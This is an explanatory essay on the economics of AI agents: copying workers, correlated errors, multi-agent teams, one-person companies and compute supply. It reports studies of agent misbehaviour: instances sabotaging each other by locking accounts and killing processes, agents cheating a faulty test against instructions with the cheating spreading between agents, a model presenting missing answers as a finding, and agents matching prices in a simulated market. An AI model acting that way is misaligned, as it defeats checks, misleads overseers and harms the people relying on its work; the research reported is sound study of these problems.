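Recent success rates fall on both sides of this line. Udinmwen reports that, according to OpenAI, agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that Fable 5 produced work a paying client would accept on 15.8% of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. Many of those projects involve video, audio or architectural drawing, so the rate for desk work could be higher. But The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*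 reports that Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks in a test that imitates office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files.

Failed attempts can use up time as well as money. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write exercises for training other models, and its figures for each usable exercise include the time and money spent on rejected ones. Each usable exercise from Kimi K3 cost about $12 and took around four hours, most of which went on failed attempts.

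Even the newest models need correcting. No model passed Epoch AI's November 2026 test, in which Hong found that Fable 5.2 met 82% of the marking criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models came closest to passing on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor would. Meeting the other 18% of the criteria may take a person more than 18% of the work, because models may be meeting the easier criteria, as Hong and colleagues warned after an earlier round. In that round, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run.

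AI drafts that are never acceptable as written can still save money if they are quick to fix. In the two-hour example, if every draft failed but the engineer could fix each one in an hour, the total would again be $83.60 per human hour. If fixing took an hour and 40 minutes, checking and fixing would take as long as doing the task from scratch, so the employer would pay for the AI without saving any of the engineer's time.

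A second AI instance could do the checking to save the engineer's time. This works where the answer is easy to verify, but on Epoch's tasks the models preferred their own output to better work by people. For now a person has to do much of the checking, and the owner of a small workshop has limited time for it.

Better models seem to reduce the hours a person has to work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others did in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so the newer model would save money on that job as long as it added less than that to the bill.

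## What changes when a worker can be copied?

A trained model can be copied without training it again, whereas a second bookkeeper takes as long to train as the first. The cost of training a model is therefore fixed, and all its users can share it.

### The price of a copy

Hanson worked out what this does to prices in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He was talking about emulated human brains, but the reasoning applies to any worker that an employer can copy. If factories can make enough computers, he expects competition to push the price of each kind of worker down to:

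price of a copy = hardware rent + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + the extra payoff needed to attract a competing supplier

Copying lowers prices most in common jobs, where many buyers share the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $1 million training a general model to specialise in furniture makers' accounts. If 10,000 workshops each run a copy, the training adds $100 to the price of each copy. Spread over the 416 hours of bookkeeping that the furniture workshop needs in a year, that is about 24 cents an hour, far less than the roughly $3.65 an hour for the home machine. If only 20 firms worldwide need the specialism, the training adds $50,000 per copy, or $120 an hour in the first year, and a bookkeeper at $40 an hour is cheaper.

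A sole supplier that sells 10,000 copies needs $100 from each to recover its $1 million, but it can earn more by charging nearly as much as the bookkeeper does until a rival spends another $1 million on a competing specialist. If the two suppliers then split the customers evenly, each sells 5,000 copies and has to recover $200 on each one. With open weights, buyers pay only for hardware, but the developer doesn't recover its $1 million from them.

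Copying also makes small differences in quality matter more. A lawyer who is slightly better than her rivals can take only as many cases as she has hours for, so the others still find work. If she could be copied, her copies could take all the cases. For this reason, Hanson expected the typical copied worker to be as capable as the very best people.

### A firm made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He is 25% sure that his description is roughly right. His main claim is that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and too little about the consequences of its being digital.

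In the firm Patel imagines, the owner copies whole teams. Copies of a small group that has built one successful product can start on a thousand others, with the same mix of skills and habits of working together. Copying a team of agents is already possible, since it consists of model files, instructions, tools and notes, which are easy to duplicate. But the copies are only as good as the original, and nobody yet has AI software engineers with the skill and judgment of Google's best, which Patel has in mind.

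Patel also pictures copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every change to its software and answering every customer. He argues that a staff of copies would no longer pursue their own interests at the firm's expense. An owner today can put one model in every management post, but experiments give reason to doubt that the copies would act as one mind.

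In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of the same model, unaware of each other, each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. With every model tested, the instances began to sabotage each other, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The result shows that identical weights don't guarantee a common purpose, because an agent's aims also come from its instructions. The test was an unusual case, since a sensible firm would not give its staff contradictory orders without telling them.

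Copies don't automatically share information with each other. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

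Patel proposes a central model that absorbs what the copies learn and sends out improved copies. He suggests sharing what they learn through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, and changes to the weights. Today's agent teams mostly rely on writing. A released model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a bookkeeping agent that discovers a customer's odd invoicing habits has to leave a note for the next instance. A developer can later train a new version on records of many instances' work, but that is a separate project. Patel's firm needs models that keep learning on the job and a reliable way to merge what thousands of them have learned without damaging what they already knew.

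If those methods become available, Patel expects successful firms to copy themselves. He borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies don't clone themselves because they consist of people. Patel also expects firms to grow larger because copies would be so easy to coordinate, although firms would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were good.

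*A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if from 2041, describes a less dramatic path in which companies automate one workflow after another, calling on specialised AI briefly at each step, and rarely use AI that resembles a person. This requires less of the models. Anthropic found that agents already work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined response, but struggle when they have to work together as long-term colleagues.

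### Why copies make the same mistakes

A cautious owner might run nine copies of the bookkeeper and let them vote on each invoice. Suppose each copy miscategorizes one invoice in ten. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong on only 0.09% of invoices. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong on 10%, the same as a single copy.

Real copies fall between these two cases, so their vote is wrong somewhere between 0.09% of the time, the rate if they err independently, and 10%, the rate if they always agree. A simple model assumes that all nine give the same answer on some share of the invoices and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors, so the vote's error rate is correlation × 10% + (1 − correlation) × 0.09%.

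| Who votes | Correlation of errors | Wrong per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| One bookkeeper | – | 100 |
| Nine copies of one model | 0.78 | 78 |
| Nine different models | 0.39 | 40 |
| Nine bookkeepers with independent errors | 0 | 1 |

The figure for copies comes from *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). It is the average for 13 small open-weight models answering questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The figure for different models comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate.

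Both studies convert the correlation among N voters into an effective number of independent votes, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation). Kohli's nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Thirty copies with a correlation of 0.78 count as 1.3, and a million copies would count as hardly more. People aren't fully independent either, and Kohli's human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same measure.

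The estimate for copies may be too pessimistic for current models. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer before the explanation, but two models reasoned first anyway, and these had a lower correlation between copies (0.66). Voting among 30 copies improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models gained at most one point. For rough numerical estimates, however, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model in most of its data.

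Agreement is therefore weak evidence that copies are right. It is limited evidence even for different models. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

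Researchers disagree about how far mixing different models helps. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. But in the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of the difference comes from what the mixture is compared with. Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixture of five models beat its average member by 22 points but fell 3.6 points short of its strongest member. An owner should probably use the best model for the job if they know which one it is, and mix models if they don't.

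Extra copies are much more useful when there is a way other than voting to identify the right answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, but at least one of 30 agents was right on 54% of the problems. Voting achieved almost none of that gain, though an automatic check could achieve most of it. So it would be sensible for the workshop's owner to have 30 copies look for the missing payment that makes the ledger agree with the bank, but not to have them vote on whether a van counts as a business expense.

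Copies also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their separate working versions of a program. When agents set prices in a simulated market, they matched each other to the penny even without a private channel. If 10,000 workshops run the same AI bookkeeper and it misreads a tax rule, all 10,000 may file the same wrong return in the same month. One corrected file could then fix the error in every workshop that installs it.

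### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Copies can share mistakes because they started out alike, and they can also pick up bad habits from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies one such habit, cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

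Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4%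 of those who saw only honest work.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

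Rejecting a cheat did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Warnings worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. In a separate experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

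Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads seems to depend a good deal on the task.

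The habit lasted within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. This is reassuring about cheating, but it may be a bad sign for Patel's firm if notes are equally poor at passing on useful lessons.

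All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary work. A bookkeeping agent could cheat in a similar way by inventing an expense to make the ledger balance. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

### When several agents beat one

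Splitting a job among copies can help even if voting doesn't, as long as the job can be split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One kind had a coordinator, one discussed the work as equals, and one did both. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results together. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, averaged over the models.

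| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and a coordinator combined what they found. The Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns, whereas a team split these steps among different agents and used its budget on messages. Teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. They also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks, which was the study's most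 robust statistical finding.

Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks per arrangement. They also gave teams and single agents the same total budget. That comparison suits someone who pays by the token, but it leaves each member of a team with less computing than an agent working alone. An owner with idle hardware could add agents without taking computing from the first one. Even then, coordination adds overhead. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose after that.

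Much larger teams have succeeded on work that suits them. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic describes how its agents took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem that a computer could check line by line, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that two months later, 1,000 agents running a newer model did it again in 30 hours, with one agent leading the other 999. That is almost nine times as fast, though some of the gain must come from the better model and the shared database described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). A proof of this kind is close to ideal for copies, because it breaks into thousands of pieces and the checking program rejects any piece that is wrong.

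The search for security flaws can also be divided well among agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 software projects, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, but they were told to search only the core of each project. Counting only flaws found there, the two methods were about equally efficient per token.

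Anthropic's teams of agents did much worse when parts of the job depended on each other. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With two older models, the share of changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew, because the agents' changes kept conflicting. With two newer models, agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes in. All the games were bad, with baffling controls, and neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste in games and their continuing need for human direction.

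## How far could one person operate as a team or a firm?

The owner of the furniture workshop could already do without employees by hiring a freelance bookkeeper every month, a driver for every delivery and a joiner for every table, but hardly anyone runs a workshop that way. Economists give two main reasons why firms employ people instead, and AI weakens both.

### Why firms employ people

The economist Ronald Coase gave the first explanation in 1937, which was that using the market has costs. For each table, the owner would have to find out what joiners charge, negotiate with one, write a contract and check that the joiner kept to it. Economists call these transaction costs. An employer does most of this only once, when hiring the joiner. On Coase's account, a firm does an activity itself if organising it internally costs less than buying it from outside.

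The other explanation is that firms save experts' time. Luis Garicano modelled firms this way in 2000, and Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to the model. Everyone in it works on problems of varying difficulty, and a person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve alone. Workers who get stuck ask an expert, and each request takes up a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on a problem. Since workers get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, one expert has time for this many of them:

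workers per expert = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If workers can solve 80% of problems on their own, and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one, an expert can support ten workers. If the expert can solve 95% of problems, the team completes 9.5 out of every ten. The same 11 people working separately would complete 8.95 in the same time, so they do better as a firm. If the workers could solve 90% on their own, the expert could support 20 of them.

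### When compute can join the staff

In Ide and Talamàs's version, firms can also rent compute and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with that knowledge could do, whether as a worker, as an expert or alone. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice, like software that suggests entries to a bookkeeper instead of closing the month's accounts itself.

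The effect of autonomous AI on firms depends on whose knowledge it matches. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, routine work becomes cheap, and many people, including some former workers, switch to supervising the AI. Firms become smaller and more numerous. Ide and Talamàs give an example with 100 million people whose knowledge is spread evenly, where helping with a job takes half as long as doing it. An AI that solves 42.5% of problems raises the number of firms from 23.6 million to 46.7 million.

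If the AI solves 85% of problems, it can solve more than the weakest experts can. Those experts go back to routine work, and the AI replaces them as adviser to the least knowledgeable workers. The number of firms rises only to 29.3 million, and both the smallest and the largest firms become larger than before. This contradicts the common expectation that companies will keep getting smaller as AI improves.

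Ide and Talamàs measure a firm's size by its output rather than its headcount. In their model, once AI is good enough, the largest firms each consist of one person supervising AI agents. In their example, the largest firm has one expert and about eight workers before AI, and one expert and about 13 agents afterwards. Each agent is the amount of compute that replaces one person.

Their owners wouldn't necessarily be rich. Firms in the model compete for compute until the rent for one agent equals what the agent could produce alone, so an owner earns only from problems that the AI can't solve:

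owner's income = number of agents × (owner's knowledge − AI's knowledge)

The table applies this to two people, with income measured in solved problems.

| Share of problems the AI solves | Agents one person can supervise | Income of someone who can solve every problem | Income of someone who can solve 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 13 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

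The best expert goes from supervising three or four agents to 200 but earns no more, because higher rent on compute offsets the gain. The person who can solve 95% of problems loses income as the AI improves. By the last row, that person has stopped supervising and does routine work, with a more knowledgeable person to ask for help.

With the weaker AI, people who can solve more than 48% of problems gain and the rest lose. With the stronger one, the bottom 63% and the top 5% gain, while everyone in between loses. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, since it is cheaper and doesn't compete with them for routine work, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore give up some output for more equality.

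The model assumes that compute is plentiful, so people's time is the binding constraint. It also assumes that there are always more problems worth solving than people and AI to solve them. When Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Finally, the model assumes that everyone can see how much everyone else knows. Every firm in the model therefore has customers, and they already know which firms are good. Someone starting a business alone usually has to work hard to find customers and to convince them that the business is good.

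### Agents that buy and sell

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, apply Coase's reasoning to AI agents. Learning prices, negotiating, and writing and monitoring contracts are mostly office work, which agents may be able to do very cheaply. The workshop's agent could ask 50 timber merchants for a price, bargain with the best three and compare each delivery with the order. The authors expect agents to change what firms do themselves and what they buy, and to lead people to attempt things that were never worth the effort before.

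AI should make it cheaper both to buy services from outside a firm and to organise work inside it. The first effect alone would shrink firms, and a single owner could buy in everything the business needed. The second is why Patel expects firms made of copies to grow. Coase's theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

Agents also bring new transaction costs, such as the congestion and obscured prices that Shahidi and colleagues mention. If asking for a quote takes no effort, a timber merchant may get thousands of requests a day from agents that will never buy, and may stop answering requests. Sellers can learn to hide charges where a buying agent won't look.

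Telling the agent what its owner wants is another problem. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about the price and how soon the sale goes through, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbours. By the same reasoning, the workshop's owner could let an agent chase unpaid bills long before letting it choose next year's chair designs.

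### How many people run companies alone?

Atlas, a service from the payments company Stripe, sets up American companies for founders. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that 63% of the corporations formed through it so far in the second quarter of 2026 had a single founder, the highest share yet.

However, median revenue in a solo startup's first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. Top-tenth founders made 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years ago. The two percentages imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in a single year.

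The median can fall without working alone becoming harder if AI encourages many people with weaker ideas to try it. That would fit Ide and Talamàs's weaker-AI case, in which former workers start firms less productive than any that existed before. But nobody has tested this explanation on the Atlas figures.

The figures are also limited evidence about one-person companies, because a solo founder here means someone without a cofounder, who may still have employees. Atlas attracts startups that want to raise money and take payments online, so its customers are a poor sample of people who work for themselves. Stripe earns money when people start companies, and Carey's article ends by advertising Atlas. The article does report one result unfavorable to solo founders. After two years, the top tenth of startups with several founders had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo ones. Among the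 top 1% of startups without outside investors, the gap was only 5%.

Official statistics cover far more businesses. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Census Bureau count of 29.8 million American businesses without employees in 2022. Their combined revenue was about $1.7 trillion, an average of $57,000 each before expenses. Hardly any of them could have been relying on AI agents at the time.

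The Census Bureau also changed its method in 2022. It had assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and it reclassified owners who reported having none. According to *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), the bureau raised its thresholds after noticing high-revenue solo businesses that didn't seem to be hiring. The number of high-earning businesses without employees then rose sharply, and an unknown part of the increase came from the new method.

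Applications to start a business are more recent and probably better evidence. They have risen faster since late 2024, while applications from businesses the bureau considers likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Tedeschi and colleagues, economists at Stripe, doubt that fraud explains the rise. A jump in 2020 coincided with a government loan programme that gave people a reason to register businesses they never meant to run, and no such programme exists now. Registrations have also risen abroad since 2017, by about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France.

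AI can't explain all of this, since much of the growth came before useful agents. New companies had already been getting smaller for two decades. J.P. Eggers, a professor at New York University, told Nolan that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago but more recently had three or four, partly because hiring contractors had become easier. AI may be speeding this up. *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a study of 50,000 startups by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They found that startups focused on AI tended to need 25% fewer employees.

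Very large one-person businesses also seem to be multiplying. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports that, by Stripe's count, the number of solo business owners earning over $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number earning over $10 million nearly tripled. This count is hard to assess because, according to Tedeschi and colleagues, Stripe can't tell which of the businesses that sign up are solo and which have employees.

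### Some companies of one

Ben Broca founded Polsia, whose agents run online businesses for their owners, in December 2025. Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026) reports that Polsia raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation while Broca was its only employee. Within months he had 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year, according to The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee*. AI answers his email, helps write the code, deals with customers and issues refunds.

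Those figures come to about $1,000 a year from each customer. At first, many customers cost Broca more than they paid, because he was paying by the token for Anthropic's Claude to handle their requests. According to 凤凰网科技, he has since switched to free Chinese open-weight models and says he saved millions of dollars by not hiring engineers. Another startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Lindy's head described the model as ten times cheaper. For companies like these, whether a customer is profitable can depend on using open-weight models, even when the models run in a data centre.

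Listen Labs, which sells AI-run customer interviews, tried doing without a human founder as well. An intern told an agent to create a viral app and to use the company's interviews to find out what people wanted. The agent tested 100 ideas and built an app that rated people's looks from a photo. Most of the people it interviewed found the name off-putting, and 78% called the score harmful. The agent then turned the app into a styling app that suggests outfits and haircuts, wrote the advertisements and attracted more than 400 paying customers.

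Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* reports that the app earned $1,293 and that the company spent $2,000 advertising it. This is roughly $3 of revenue and $5 of advertising per customer, not counting the 2,000 interviews or the 163 million tokens that the agent used. It was not quite a zero-person business, because opening an advertising account required a selfie and an identity document, and staff had to paste in the keys for the payment system and the database. The agent also wasted effort by losing track of its own research. An early study suggested that people needed to trust the app before they would pay, but the agent ignored this in the first version it built and acted on it only after several more studies had found the same thing.

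虎嗅网's *跟风“一人公司”* (2026) reports interviews with five people in China who had set out to run AI-assisted companies alone. A software architect from Chengdu had left a large technology company in January and was working nine or ten hours a day, six days a week. His AI subscription cost 150 yuan a month, compared with 7,000 or 8,000 for a marketing employee. After half a year, the two products he had launched had no users and he had earned nothing. A product manager in Hangzhou built four products in two months, but none caught on, and his company's account fell to 986 yuan. He also had to pay for his own social insurance without an employer's contribution.

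A third founder spent two weeks on a stock-picking tool before finding out that he couldn't get the live share prices it needed. A fourth, a programmer, lost a 100,000-yuan consulting contract and went back to a job. The fifth, who had a modest income, had looked at 50 or 60 similar companies and estimated that about 20% made enough to live on and under 10% made as much as a job would pay. His estimate is informal, and the article is about disappointment, so it may be too gloomy. But American business news mostly covers successful founders, so it gives too optimistic a picture.

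A successful one-person company can still outgrow its owner. Maor Shlomo started Base44 on his own after spending seven years building a company of more than 100 people. Base44 lets customers create software by describing it. Within a month of its launch in February 2025 it had made nearly $1.5 million, and in June the website company Wix bought it for $80 million. Shlomo told Nolan that he used to set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check the servers, which once let him catch a failure within ten minutes instead of six hours. He used agents to test the software and sort complaints, but he shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the messages himself. He sold the company partly because he lacked Wix's skill in consumer marketing.

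### How many agents can one owner direct?

Suppose each agent does about as much work in a day as one employee, and the owner needs 15 minutes a day per agent to read its work, answer its questions and correct its mistakes. In an eight-hour day, the owner could direct 32 agents if they did nothing else, or 16 if they kept half the day for customers, suppliers and decisions.

| Review needed for each agent | Agents, if the owner reviews all day | Agents, if the owner reviews for half the day |
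|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes a day | 96 | 48 |
| 15 minutes a day | 32 | 16 |
| 80 minutes a day | 6 | 3 |

The last row assumes 20 minutes of checking for every two-hour task, as in the earlier example of the engineer. At that rate, an owner could direct a small team but could hardly direct a company.

Software can also do far more in a day than one employee. At 16 minutes for each hour's worth of bookkeeping, the home computer could do about 90 hours' worth in 24 hours, or the daily work of 11 employees. If the owner spent 15 minutes reviewing each employee's worth of daily work, checking one computer's output would take nearly three hours a day. Three computers, costing about $18,000 in total, would produce more than the owner could review in eight hours. Somebody working alone could therefore run out of time for review long before they ran out of money for hardware.

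Setting up and repairing agents also takes time. Rentier Digital's *He Pays Claude $40K/Month to Replace His Team* reports that Andrew Wilkinson, an investor who spends $40,000 a month on Claude, estimated his time as 50% debugging, 30% setup and 20% real output. This is one man's rough estimate, reported by a blog, but if other owners have similar trouble, 15 minutes per agent is optimistic for now.

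The owner could save time by looking only at problems that the agents couldn't solve. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this lets one person supervise 200 agents that each solve 99% of their problems. But workers in the model always know when they are stuck and ask for help. Real agents sometimes confidently hand in wrong work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it presented missing answers as a finding. The owner would miss these mistakes by waiting to be asked, and so has to check at least a sample of all the work.

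No firm in the model appoints an AI manager, because the manager would have the same knowledge as the agents below it and couldn't solve anything they couldn't. In practice, a second instance of the same AI does catch slips, but it also tends to share the first one's misunderstandings.

Agents need much less of a person's attention when a computer can verify the result. For example, dozens of agents wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. The proof-checking program Lean verified the 13 million lines of proof, so nobody had to read them to know they were right.

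Peng had help. A small team started the run, and his group at Columbia University had built the platform that the agents worked on. Without it, the agents in the first attempts lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to the platform, which kept a shared map of the theorems still to prove and how each depended on the others. Agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several false ones early.

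The work was also expensive. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price, not counting what they read. But Anthropic's researchers also ran a much smaller project on three personal subscriptions, which a private person could afford. In three days, the agents in that project proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Software can be similar. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that needs no human judge. Carlini and Peng also knew from the start exactly what they wanted, and neither had to find a customer for it.

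### What stays scarce

The product manager in Hangzhou can now build a demonstration website in two hours instead of a month. His competitors can too, so a finished product is worth less and customers are harder to win. Carey's figures suggest how much customers matter. Nearly 30% of the top solo founders' customers came back the following month, compared with 8% for founders in the middle. The top founders were also selling in ten countries on average within their first month, compared with three for the median founder. AI can write and translate advertisements, but it can do the same for competitors, and all of them are competing for a limited number of readers.

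Trust takes longer to build than software. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, a tool for planning new products, with nine agents that handle work such as answering sales enquiries and managing her calendar. The company has more than 100,000 users and could make over $1 million in profit this year. Vo had been a technology executive before she started it, and she credits its success more to her industry contacts and reputation than to AI, which she thinks people overrate as a shortcut. Customers may also want a particular person to answer for the company's mistakes, which an agent can't do.

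Deciding what to build and noticing when expert-sounding work is wrong are also hard to hand over to AI. In an experiment with Microsoft, Eggers had business students use agents to try to build startups from scratch. The agents did separate tasks well and sped up brainstorming, but the students took much of the output on faith because nobody in the room had deep knowledge of all the fields involved. Better AI would reduce this problem, and an AI that matched a professional in each field might remove most of it, but the owner would still have to choose between plans that all looked competent.

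Even an owner with good judgement may struggle to protect a one-person firm's income from competitors. Troy Johnston runs an app in Florida that helps people get the most from their credit cards. He has no employees and makes about $3,000 a month. He used AI to write the app and worries that anyone else could do the same. If rivals can download the same model and copy his idea, competition will push the price of such a service down towards the cost of running it, which would benefit users but reduce Johnston's income.

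Owners are in a stronger position if they have knowledge that their rivals lack and can't get from AI. Dana Snyder, a consultant to charities with no technical background, spent six months using AI to turn her own method into software that guides them through setting up a monthly giving programme. Nolan reports that she aimed it at the roughly 93% of American nonprofits that are too small to afford a human consultant. A rival could copy her software quickly but would also need her method and her standing with charities. She would lose her advantage once an AI model that anyone can download gave advice as good as hers.

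## Why would compute become the binding constraint, and who would own it?

If bookkeepers were files, a country could have as many of them as its chips could run:

number of instances = total compute ÷ compute per instance

People would keep starting instances as long as each one earned more than it cost. If they ran out of chips while there was still profitable work to do, compute would be the binding constraint, and chip owners could charge more for their use.

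### How many workers could the world's chips run?

If the world's AI chips performed 10^21 operations a second and each AI worker needed 10^15, Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, the chips could run a million workers. A language model may need far less. One that uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 100 billion × 50 operations a second, or 10^13, so the same chips could run 100 million instances.

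The real stock is much larger than 10^21. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the total 8-bit arithmetic that all AI chips can do divided by what one Nvidia H100 can do (*AI Chip Sales*). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 2 × 10^15 operations a second each, that comes to 4 × 10^22 operations a second.

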